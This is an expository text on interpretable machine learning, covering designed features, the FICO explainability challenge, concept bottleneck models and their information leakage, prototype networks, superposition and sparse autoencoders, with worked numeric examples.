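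The colleague replied with the point mentioned earlier, that models are abstractions people can understand. He compared them to triangles in geometry. Triangles on a plane are good enough for navigating short distances, and triangles on a sphere for long ones. More people understand plane triangles, but both kinds can be understood completely. So the fact that people can't explain their own perception doesn't justify a model that nobody can explain.

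This seems right as a reply to that excuse, but it doesn't refute the argument that an understandable model of handwriting would be less accurate than an opaque one. A simplified model can be too inaccurate for some uses, as plane geometry is for navigating across an ocean.

A better objection is that designers don't have to copy human perception. People probably don't recognise a 7 by comparing the darkness of two rectangles, but Haar features, which make this comparison, made boosted stumps far more accurate than pixels did. People can define many features they don't use themselves, and some work well. The best convolutional networks still made fewer errors on the same digits, so the designed features may well have left something out.

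The premise also conflates the ability to specify a feature in advance with the ability to recognise it later. A person who couldn't have listed a feature before training may still recognise it when shown what a trained model responds to. If so, a learned representation needn't stay opaque just because nobody could have designed it.

### Clouds in the Arctic

The Arctic cloud study described earlier (Shi et al., 2008) is direct evidence against the premise about unstated features, because satellite images are raw signals and three designed features were enough to classify them accurately.

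Their classifier used quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class that makes it more likely. With three features, this takes only nine numbers per class (three averages and six that describe how the features vary), plus the share of examples in each class.

The satellite viewed each place from several angles, which probably helped. A cloud floats above the surface, so it shifts against the background when the angle changes, while ice stays where it is. Experts can work out a difference like this from physics, without consulting their own perception. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a cat differs from a dog in a photograph, or of how people move their pens when they write. Whether people can state good features therefore depends on the signal and on what is known about it.

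### A loan model that didn't need a black box

The best-known counterexample comes from the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, organized by Google, several universities and FICO, a company that produces credit scores. FICO supplied a table of data on thousands of anonymous people with loans secured on their homes. Contestants had to build a black box that predicted who would default, and then explain it.

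A team from Duke University, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, found within a week or two that the black box was unnecessary. All their methods, from deep neural networks to linear models, differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, within the margin of sampling error. So they broke the rules and submitted an interpretable model. The judges didn't choose it as the winner, but FICO gave it an award after its own evaluation.

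The model had two additive layers. In the first, several small models each scored one aspect of a person's credit history. The second combined their scores. As an invented example, suppose that someone has a risk score of 0.8 for late payments, 0.3 for debt and 0.5 for length of credit history:

total = −2 + 2 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.55

Converting this from log-odds in the usual way gives a 63% risk of default. A customer can see that late payments contribute most, then look inside that small model to find out which payments matter.

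Before the organisers announced the results, a speaker asked the audience to imagine that they needed an operation. They could choose a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing them, or a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance. All but one voted for the robot. Rudin objects that the audience wasn't offered an equally good robot that could explain itself. The vote showed that people will accept opacity in exchange for enough accuracy, but opaque models had no such accuracy advantage on the challenge's data.

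The credit case, if anything, supports the claim that a simple rule depends on its representation. Lipton lists some of the inputs to FICO's credit models, such as the average age of a person's accounts, their debt ratio and the number of late payments. Each is a designed feature that summarises a long record of transactions. When people have already put that much knowledge into the features, an elaborate model has less left to learn. The Arctic classifier worked for the same reason, except that the researchers had to design the features themselves.

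### Many models with nearly the same error

Rudin has a general argument for expecting more cases like the credit data. Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often predict about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

error of the model ≤ lowest possible error + ε

If the lowest possible error is 8% and ε is half a percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 8.5%. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains some simple models.

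One of her examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest if the person has more than three prior crimes, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior crimes. In data from Broward County, Florida, the model was as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary black box that courts use widely.

Nobody can list every model in a Rashomon set, but Jessica Hullman's colleague describes a practical test. A developer trains several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they all have about the same accuracy, many untried models probably do too, and a search for an interpretable one is likely to succeed.

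Noise in the outcome probably explains much of this. Whether someone is arrested again depends on police patrols, jobs, friendships and luck, most of which the data don't include. This limits how accurate any model can be, and a simple model can reach that limit. Handwritten digits have much less noise, since people misread very few of them, so a model that misses a subtle pattern will have a noticeably higher error rate. We should therefore expect the Rashomon argument to work better for records of human behaviour than for images, even apart from what the inputs mean.

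### Why a large set may contain nothing readable

A large Rashomon set may not contain an interpretable model. There are endless ways to change each weight of an accurate neural network by a tiny amount, and almost all of them leave its accuracy unchanged. The resulting models make the set enormous, but each is as opaque as the original.

It may also contain a simple but uninterpretable model, such as a rule with two thresholds on the anonymous columns of the credit card data.

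Experiments by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) support a weaker version of Rudin's claim. They trained image classifiers, language systems and models of clinical risk several times each, changing only the random starting weights. The versions of each model were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test data but differed much more in other respects, such as how well they performed when the input changed in irrelevant ways. So developers can often improve a second property without losing accuracy. Interpretability may be one such property, but turning a neural network into something a person can read is a much bigger change than choosing the best of several versions.

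For images, the evidence is mixed. Chaofan Chen and colleagues built a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training images, so it can justify its identification of a bird's species by pointing to a similar wing or beak. It correctly identified about 80% of the pictures in a standard bird dataset, while the best model of the time identified 89%. Rudin, who worked on the network, writes that constraints like this have not reduced accuracy even in computer vision. Her claim is consistent with that gap if she is comparing a constrained network with a similar unconstrained one. A developer who only wants the highest accuracy would compare it with the best model instead.

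### Where tables stand

The evidence for tabular data extends beyond a single competition. INSEAD, a business school, reports a study with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp that compared interpretable and black-box models on nearly 100 benchmark classification datasets, covering subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and purchasing. On almost 70% of the datasets, a more explainable model could replace the black box without loss of accuracy.

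That is too many for the credit data to be a fluke, and smaller reports describe similar results. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's post, someone who was estimating the fire risk of individual electricity poles described starting with random forests and boosted trees, then finding that logistic regression on the same variables predicted equally well. The child welfare team called its loss from retraining on interpretable features "almost negligible".

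On the remaining 30% or so of INSEAD's datasets, the more explainable models were less accurate. An example in slides by Hinton and colleagues suggests why this can happen even when every column has a clear meaning. In credit card fraud detection, there may be no rules that are both simple and reliable, so a model has to combine a very large number of weak ones. The rules also have to keep changing because fraudsters change their methods.

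A model like that is hard to understand because it has so many parts, even if every input can be named. A bank could know exactly what "third purchase abroad within an hour" means and still be unable to follow how ten thousand such conditions combine. If the model only adds them, the bank can collect all the conditions on one feature into a single curve. If they depend on each other in groups of five or six, the bank can't simplify the model this way. So when opaque models are more accurate on tabular data, the opacity usually lies in the calculations, and the inputs can stay readable.

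The 70% figure also depends on which models the interpretable ones were compared with. For years, these were usually boosted trees. Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative, pretrained on large numbers of tables so that they can make predictions for a new table with little or no further training. An additive model that matches boosted trees may not match these. The large 2026 comparison by Billa and colleagues can't settle whether it does, because all 16 of its methods were interpretable.

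With tabular data, a developer can train an additive model and the strongest available black box on the same data and compare their accuracy. Rudin would allow a black box for high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model is as accurate. Lipton, by contrast, worries that choosing a transparent model to win doctors' trust now could leave patients worse off in the long run if the model is less accurate. He also suggests that the demand for transparency may just be an institution's prejudice against new methods.

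Small differences rarely justify either worry. If a model is right 85% of the time on a test set of 1,000 cases, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. A black box that scores one point higher on such a test may be no better at all. To find out, the developer would need a larger test set, or would have to look at the individual cases where the two models disagree and count how often each is right.

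## Models that predict named concepts first

People can agree on whether a digit has a loop even if they can't write a program that reliably finds loops. Concept bottleneck models rely on this kind of agreement. Someone chooses a list of named concepts, people label examples of each, and a neural network learns to detect them. A second, smaller model then predicts the answer from the concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this idea after ordinary neural networks had overtaken earlier versions in accuracy. They compare it to feature engineering, except that the function that computes each feature is learned rather than written by hand.

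### Two functions and three ways to train them

If x is the raw input, the model is

concepts = g(x)

prediction = f(concepts) = f(g(x))

Usually g is a deep network with one output per concept, and f can be as simple as a weighted sum. The concepts are a bottleneck because f does not take the image as input. To convert an ordinary network, a developer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty for differences between those units' outputs and the concept labels. Each training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer, but the trained model can make predictions from an image alone.

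Koh and colleagues compared three training methods:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from images and f to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two functions work together only after training.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise the error in the answer + λ × the error in the concepts.

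As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training and the concepts lose their meaning. A very large λ makes joint training equivalent to sequential training.

### A 9 with a gap in its loop

Suppose a model only has to tell 7s from 9s, using the concepts "closed loop" and "horizontal top stroke". (The numbers are invented.) Training has produced these formulas for f:

score for "7" = 0.5 − 3 × loop + 2 × top stroke

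score for "9" = −0.5 + 3 × loop − 1 × top stroke

Suppose someone writes a 9 with a gap in the loop. From the 784 grey values, g computes 0.3 for the loop and 0.6 for the top stroke. The 7 scores 0.5 − 0.9 + 1.2 = 0.8 and the 9 scores −0.5 + 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model predicts a 7.

A person who looks at the concept scores can see what went wrong. They decide that the writer meant to close the loop, so they change the 0.3 to 1. The 7 now scores −1.3 and the 9 scores 1.9, which corrects the prediction without retraining.

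Everything from the two concept scores onwards has a meaning, including the weights, although a weight can mislead if the concepts are correlated. The step from 784 pixels to the number 0.3 is as opaque as in any other network. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) applied explanation methods to that step and found that the concepts matched nothing meaningful in the input. Such methods are unreliable, but the result is a reason not to assume that a unit labelled "loop" responds to loops. The part of the model after the bottleneck can pass Lipton's test, but the whole model fails it.

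Even f, the part that predicts the label from the concepts, is decomposable only if it is simple. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a three-layer network as f, so its weights were hard to interpret. Replacing it with a single linear layer left the accuracy about the same, but correcting the predicted concepts then improved the model's predictions less, and they couldn't explain why.

How people label the concepts also matters. For photographs of birds, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote, because the original labels were noisy. Doing the same for digits would mean labeling every 4 as having no loop, even the 4s that people close at the top. "Closed loop" would then mean "is a 0, 6, 8 or 9", so the label would describe the digit the model has to predict more than the image itself.

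### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The x-ray task was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The bird task was to identify 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives Koh and colleagues' results. The x-ray column shows the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a grading mistake.

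| Model | X-ray error | Bird error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network, trained without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network with no narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On the birds, it reduced accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points compared with the same network trained without concepts. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list omits little of what determines it.

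Koh and colleagues also worked out when a bottleneck should help, for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. With k concepts, d raw inputs and plenty of training data, they found that

(avoidable error with bottleneck) / (avoidable error without) ≤ (k/d × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the answers and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, answer noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1, or a tenth. A short list of cleanly labelled concepts gives training a much easier problem. On the x-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it.

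Predicting concepts first can also make a model less reliant on some shortcuts. In one test, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then switched the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the jointly trained bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background doesn't predict it well.

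Correcting the predicted concepts reduced error substantially. On the x-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections were simulated using the dataset's labels, so a radiologist, who sometimes makes mistakes, might reduce the error less. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's concepts no longer closely matched their names.

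### Concept scores that carry extra information

The drift is one form of leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond what its name describes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage on MNIST with a bottleneck they designed to be useless. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained equal numbers of odd and even digits but no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A model that used only those values could do no better than guessing, at 50% accuracy.

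The bottleneck model was right 69% of the time. It was trained sequentially, so g learned to predict the concepts without using the task labels.

The explanation is that g outputs a probability, and its "no" comes in degrees. It might give a 7 a score of 0.08 for "is a 4" and a 0 a score of 0.01. Both scores mean "no", but f can learn that the higher one suggests an odd digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two scores roughly tracked the main direction in which the images varied, and that a model could predict odd or even from that direction alone with 86% accuracy. (*GlanceNets* (2022) describes a version of the test in which the model first learns the two concepts from labelled images and then encodes only the other eight digits.)

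*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor using the true concepts. By that measure, the parity model leaked 19 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 69% accuracy would reasonably conclude that resembling a 4 or a 5 is related to being odd.

This happens even when the concepts have no meaning. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by whether a random weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. They then predicted whether the digit in an image (0, 1, 6 or 7) was odd or even, using either the concepts' true yes-or-no values or their predicted scores.

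| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network reached 99% accuracy when it predicted directly from the pixels. With enough concepts, then, the concept scores carry most of the image's information through the bottleneck, whatever the concepts are called, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a concept list explains a task.

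Leakage gets worse when the list omits something important. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of them are true. If a model knows only two of the concepts, they settle the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise it has to guess. Its best possible accuracy is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

The paper gives the maximum as about 83%, which seems to be a mistake, since a network trained on the two true concepts got exactly 75%. Joint models with only those two concepts exceeded 90% when λ was small, by encoding the third concept in the scores of the other two.

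### Remedies for leakage

Training g without reference to the task doesn't prevent leakage, since the parity test had already done that. Mahinpei and colleagues tried two other remedies. They gave the bottleneck a spare unit to absorb the missing concept, but it didn't do so consistently, and the named units still leaked. They also tested a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but they could still predict each concept from units assigned to the others, because uncorrelated quantities can share a lot of information.

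Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f reduces leakage. In the parity test, every image would then give the same two zeros. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage still occurs with binary concepts, though it is weaker.

Rounding lowers accuracy, because f can no longer use the leaked information to make up for a poor concept list. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, made two changes to recover the lost accuracy. In their model, g predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions, so it can learn that an animal with scales has no fur. They also added a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no units for information the concept list omits. They report that rounded models with these changes were about as accurate as leaking ones, and much better at using corrections.

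The side channel is opaque, but at least it is openly so. Havasi and colleagues measure how much a model needs it with a completeness score:

completeness = information about the answer in the concepts / information about the answer in the concepts and the image together

A score of 1 means the concepts contain everything relevant, and the two concepts in the parity test would score 0. When a user needs an explanation that uses only named concepts, the model can average over the likely values of the unnamed units instead of computing them from the image.

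Newer designs don't always leak less. Concept embedding models describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, which leaves more room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that this may make them less interpretable than the original design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared the leakage of four designs, measured by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.05, concept embeddings 0.10 and a probabilistic variant 0.11. The fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image, which is a good reason not to rank models by leakage alone. Each design was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

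Leakage is hard to notice in use because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The paper proposes a check that extends the idea behind the parity test. A researcher takes the concepts least related to the answer and trains one classifier on their true values and another on their predicted values. If the second does better, the predicted values must contain extra information.

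### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

Leakage also undermines the ability to correct concepts. Havasi and colleagues describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't separate cats from dogs because both animals have fur and a tail. A leaking model can separate them by scoring fur slightly higher than tail for cats and the reverse for dogs.

Suppose a photograph of a dog gets 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. Fur minus tail is −0.05, so the model correctly predicts a dog. A user sees that the animal clearly has fur and changes 0.90 to 1. The difference becomes +0.05, and the model predicts a cat. The user was right about the fur, but the change destroyed the code that f relied on.

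Researchers disagree about whether to remove all leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some leakage, and that leakage can be benign if correcting the concepts still works. Its proposed training method rewards the model for answering well when every concept is set to its true value.

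But users rarely correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird classifiers, each with an unnamed side channel, on 80 different sets of 50 concepts. They then simulated 512 orders in which a person might correct the concepts. With the earlier training method, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some intermediate point was higher than before any correction.

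Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each step that makes things worse:

penalty = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The worst increase in loss along the way averaged only 0.0004, down from 0.0054, which is probably too small for most users to notice. However, the corrections were always true and came in random order, whereas a person would tend to correct whatever looks most wrong.

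### Prototype parts

A model can also point to examples instead of naming concepts. The bird classifier mentioned earlier, ProtoPNet, learns ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, made each prototype identical to the network's representation of a patch in a real training photograph, so a user can look at it. For a new image, the network computes how far each patch is from each prototype, converts the distance d to a similarity and keeps the best match:

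similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one example, a bird's head had a similarity of 6.5 to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and its wing a similarity of 4.4 to that species' wing.

ProtoPNet needs no concept labels. On cropped photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers, and it was more accurate in two of six cases. The accuracy of about 80% mentioned earlier was for full photographs and came from adding the outputs of three ProtoPNets, so a full explanation involves three sets of prototypes. None of the three exceeded 76% alone.

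*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, explains that researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its final layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts. The distance between an image patch and a prototype is harder to interpret because it compares hidden activations. A user can see that the network scored two wings as similar, but not whether the score reflects their colour, stripes or lighting.

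### Questions written by a language model

Labelling named concepts by hand takes a lot of work. Marking 112 attributes on each of the 11,788 bird photographs requires more than 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements. Language models can now do much of this work, especially for text. A typical system prompts a language model to propose questions that might help with the task and to answer them for every example, then fits a linear model or a decision tree to the answers.

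The proposals are often better if the model can compare examples. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a method that shows a language model two items at a time and asks which features distinguish them. A statistical model then combines the explanations from many pairs into a list of features, with a score for each item on each feature. On a collection of online debates, the method found several interpretable features associated with persuasion and was about as accurate at prediction as established methods. The idea predates language models. Koh and colleagues mention a 2015 project in which crowdworkers named the differences between pairs of examples, and the resulting concepts helped models recognise painters and detect dishonest reviews.

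*ACT* (2025) puts the questions in a decision tree. A node for detecting spam might contain the question "Does the message press the reader to act at once?", and the language model's answer decides which branch the message follows. An older kind of tree, which tests for single words such as "urgent", could easily miss a rephrased threat or a joke. The best version of the tree was on average 4.7 and 5.1 percentage points more accurate than two tools that automatically improve a language model's instructions, across several datasets and language models. It was also competitive with strong opaque text classifiers. Reporting the best of several versions may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

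Once the features are good, a more complicated final model seems to add little. *IDEA* (2026) fits a logistic regression to factors that a language model has assessed. Replacing the regression with a small neural network raised accuracy by an average of 0.7% across three datasets, and the difference was not statistically significant on any of them. The credit competition had a similar result.

These accuracy figures don't show that the answers are faithful, meaning that each one responds only to its own question. A language model that has read a whole message may recognise it as spam and answer "yes" to every suspicious-sounding question. The tree would then be accurate, but its questions wouldn't be the real reasons for its predictions. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for this than scores do, but a hundred of them can still carry a lot of information, as the random concepts showed. A direct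 check would be to have people answer the same questions for a few hundred examples and compare their answers with the language model's, particularly on messages whose class would suggest the wrong answers.

The case for *ACT*'s readability rests partly on its developers' own inspection of the trees, and experts may judge the questions differently. Relying on the developers is reasonable for spam and film reviews, which anyone can judge. For loans or diagnoses, a bank or hospital would want its own specialists to remove vague, irrelevant or improper questions before anyone fits the final model. Deleting a question from these systems takes seconds, but the final model must then be refitted because the weights on related questions may change.

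Concept bottleneck language models contain a layer with one unit for each named concept, such as "negative tone" or "mentions a price". When they classify texts, they work much like the bird classifier. When they generate text, the aim is to let a user change the output by turning a concept up or down. But no practical list of concepts determines whether the next word should be "sofa" or "couch", so a model that writes fluently also needs an unnamed channel. Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that such a channel may carry the same concept the user is trying to change. Turning down "negative tone" would then have little effect.

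## Interpretable parts inside neural networks

Like the units of an ordinary hidden layer, those in the unnamed channel of a concept bottleneck language model have no names after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, look for the meanings of such units after training. The obvious part to interpret is the neuron, a single unit of a hidden layer.

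Many hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be interpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this encourages training to line up features with neurons. Without that function, the choice of neurons would be arbitrary. A layer that computes a and b could compute a + b and a − b instead, and the next layer's weights could undo the change, leaving every prediction the same.

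Some neurons have a clear meaning, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. But many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons with a clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

### Splitting a layer into features

Olah (2022) argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that even if single neurons are the wrong parts to study, a layer can't be understood as a whole, because the space of possible activations is too large. If neurons were only on or off, a layer of 300 would still have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. He compares the problem to reconstructing a computer program from its binary code. A computer's memory also has an astronomical number of states, but people can understand it because it splits into variables,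 each with its own meaning.

The same argument applies to weights. A programmer can't understand the line of code y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so Olah concludes that people can understand the weight only if they understand both activations. In a neural network, meeting Lipton's requirement that each parameter have an explanation therefore depends on first finding interpretable activations.

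Olah considers the objection that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so an explanation could ignore the rest. He replies that even this part has a great many dimensions, since almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

Elhage and colleagues call a layer's activations decomposable if they split into features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of the other features. "Has a closed loop" would qualify, because it means the same thing in a thick digit and a thin one. What a pixel's darkness implies depends on the pixels around it, so it wouldn't qualify.

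Unlike Lipton, Elhage and colleagues don't require people to understand the features. They want to allow for cases such as a protein-folding model that has learned a chemical structure no scientist yet recognises. A layer could therefore be decomposable in their sense and still fail Lipton's test.

They also expect features to correspond to directions. Each feature has its own list of numbers W, with one number per neuron, and the layer's activations are the sum

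x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each x is the strength of one feature. Elhage and colleagues treat both properties as hypotheses about real networks.

### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles to each other. They can still store three features, with some errors, if the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

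To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's output by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the neurons' outputs are 1 and 0. The reading for feature 1 is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. The reading for feature 2 is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for feature 3 is also −0.5, although neither feature is active. A ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors.

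| Active features | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and the cut-off can't correct this because both readings are positive. When all three are active, their directions cancel out, so the layer looks the same as when no feature is active.

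Elhage and colleagues call the storage of more features than dimensions superposition. It pays only when features are rarely active together. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and always has a strength of 1. The average squared error of the triangle is then

1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess p for the third. This arrangement has an average squared error of p − p². If each feature is active 5% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.004 and the alternative's is about 0.048. If each is active half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.25. The two arrangements have equal errors when p is one third.

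About four in ten handwritten digits have a closed loop, so by this calculation a digit classifier would gain little from storing a loop feature in superposition. A language model would gain far more, because a feature such as "mentions Albert Einstein" applies to very few texts.

The triangle also shows how a polysemantic neuron can arise. The second neuron's output is 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃, so it responds to two features that may have nothing in common. Each feature has a definite direction, but someone who looks at one neuron at a time won't find it.

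To test whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. One network had five features of unequal importance and a two-dimensional layer. When the features were often active, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU stored no more features than they had dimensions.

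Later work with similar toy networks suggests that developers can partly control how much superposition occurs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used 1,000 artificial features and found that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks large weights, changed the amount of superposition. More frequent features also tended to be better represented.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the features and how often they occurred. Nobody has this information for a real network, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise.

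### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, a researcher has to recover their directions without knowing them in advance. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Like the digit autoencoder described earlier, it learns to rebuild its input, which in this case is a layer's activations. But its middle layer is usually wider than its input, and only a few of the middle units are active at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its general form:

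f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

Here x is the list of activations, f the outputs of the middle units and x̂ the rebuilt activations. The function σ allows no negative outputs and sets most of them to zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more units are active or their outputs get larger, and λ determines how much the penalty counts. (Some versions add a further term to revive units that are never active.)

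A dictionary feature is one of these middle units, together with the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

The triangle helps explain why the penalty is useful. If only feature 2 is active, the neurons' outputs are −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary that contains W₂ can rebuild these outputs with one entry, whereas a dictionary of the two neurons' own directions needs two. The penalty therefore favours the original feature directions, as long as the features are rarely active together.

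### What changes when the dictionary grows

The developer chooses how many features the dictionary has, and that number affects which features appear. In one early example, a small dictionary had a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

Leask and colleagues studied this effect with eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some features reduced the reconstruction error, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

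Other features in the larger dictionaries seemed to be combinations of features from the smaller ones. The penalty can cause this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs only one and incurs a smaller penalty, although the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

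To split such combinations into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This autoencoder broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

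Feature splitting matters little for decomposability because a feature that splits further can still have a plain meaning, as "Einstein" does. Users of an additive model can likewise read a finished curve without examining the small trees behind it. But splitting undermines the claim that a dictionary lists the network's own parts, since dictionaries of different sizes list different parts.

Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. The largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest, but its average squared error was only 58% lower (1.14, down from 2.72). The network may rely on what the dictionary still leaves out, and someone who studies only the dictionary's features would miss this.

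Leask and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders may be useful, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to find one that suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity, where one entry may still cover unrelated things, and redundancy, where several entries may cover the same thing, in sparse autoencoder dictionaries.

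### Comparisons with simple classifiers

If dictionary features match the concepts a language model uses, they should make it easier to detect those concepts in its activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and happy tweets. They trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, directly on the activations.

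Classifiers that used dictionary features performed best on only 2.2% of the datasets. They had no consistent advantage even when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, which are the conditions where a good set of concepts should help most.

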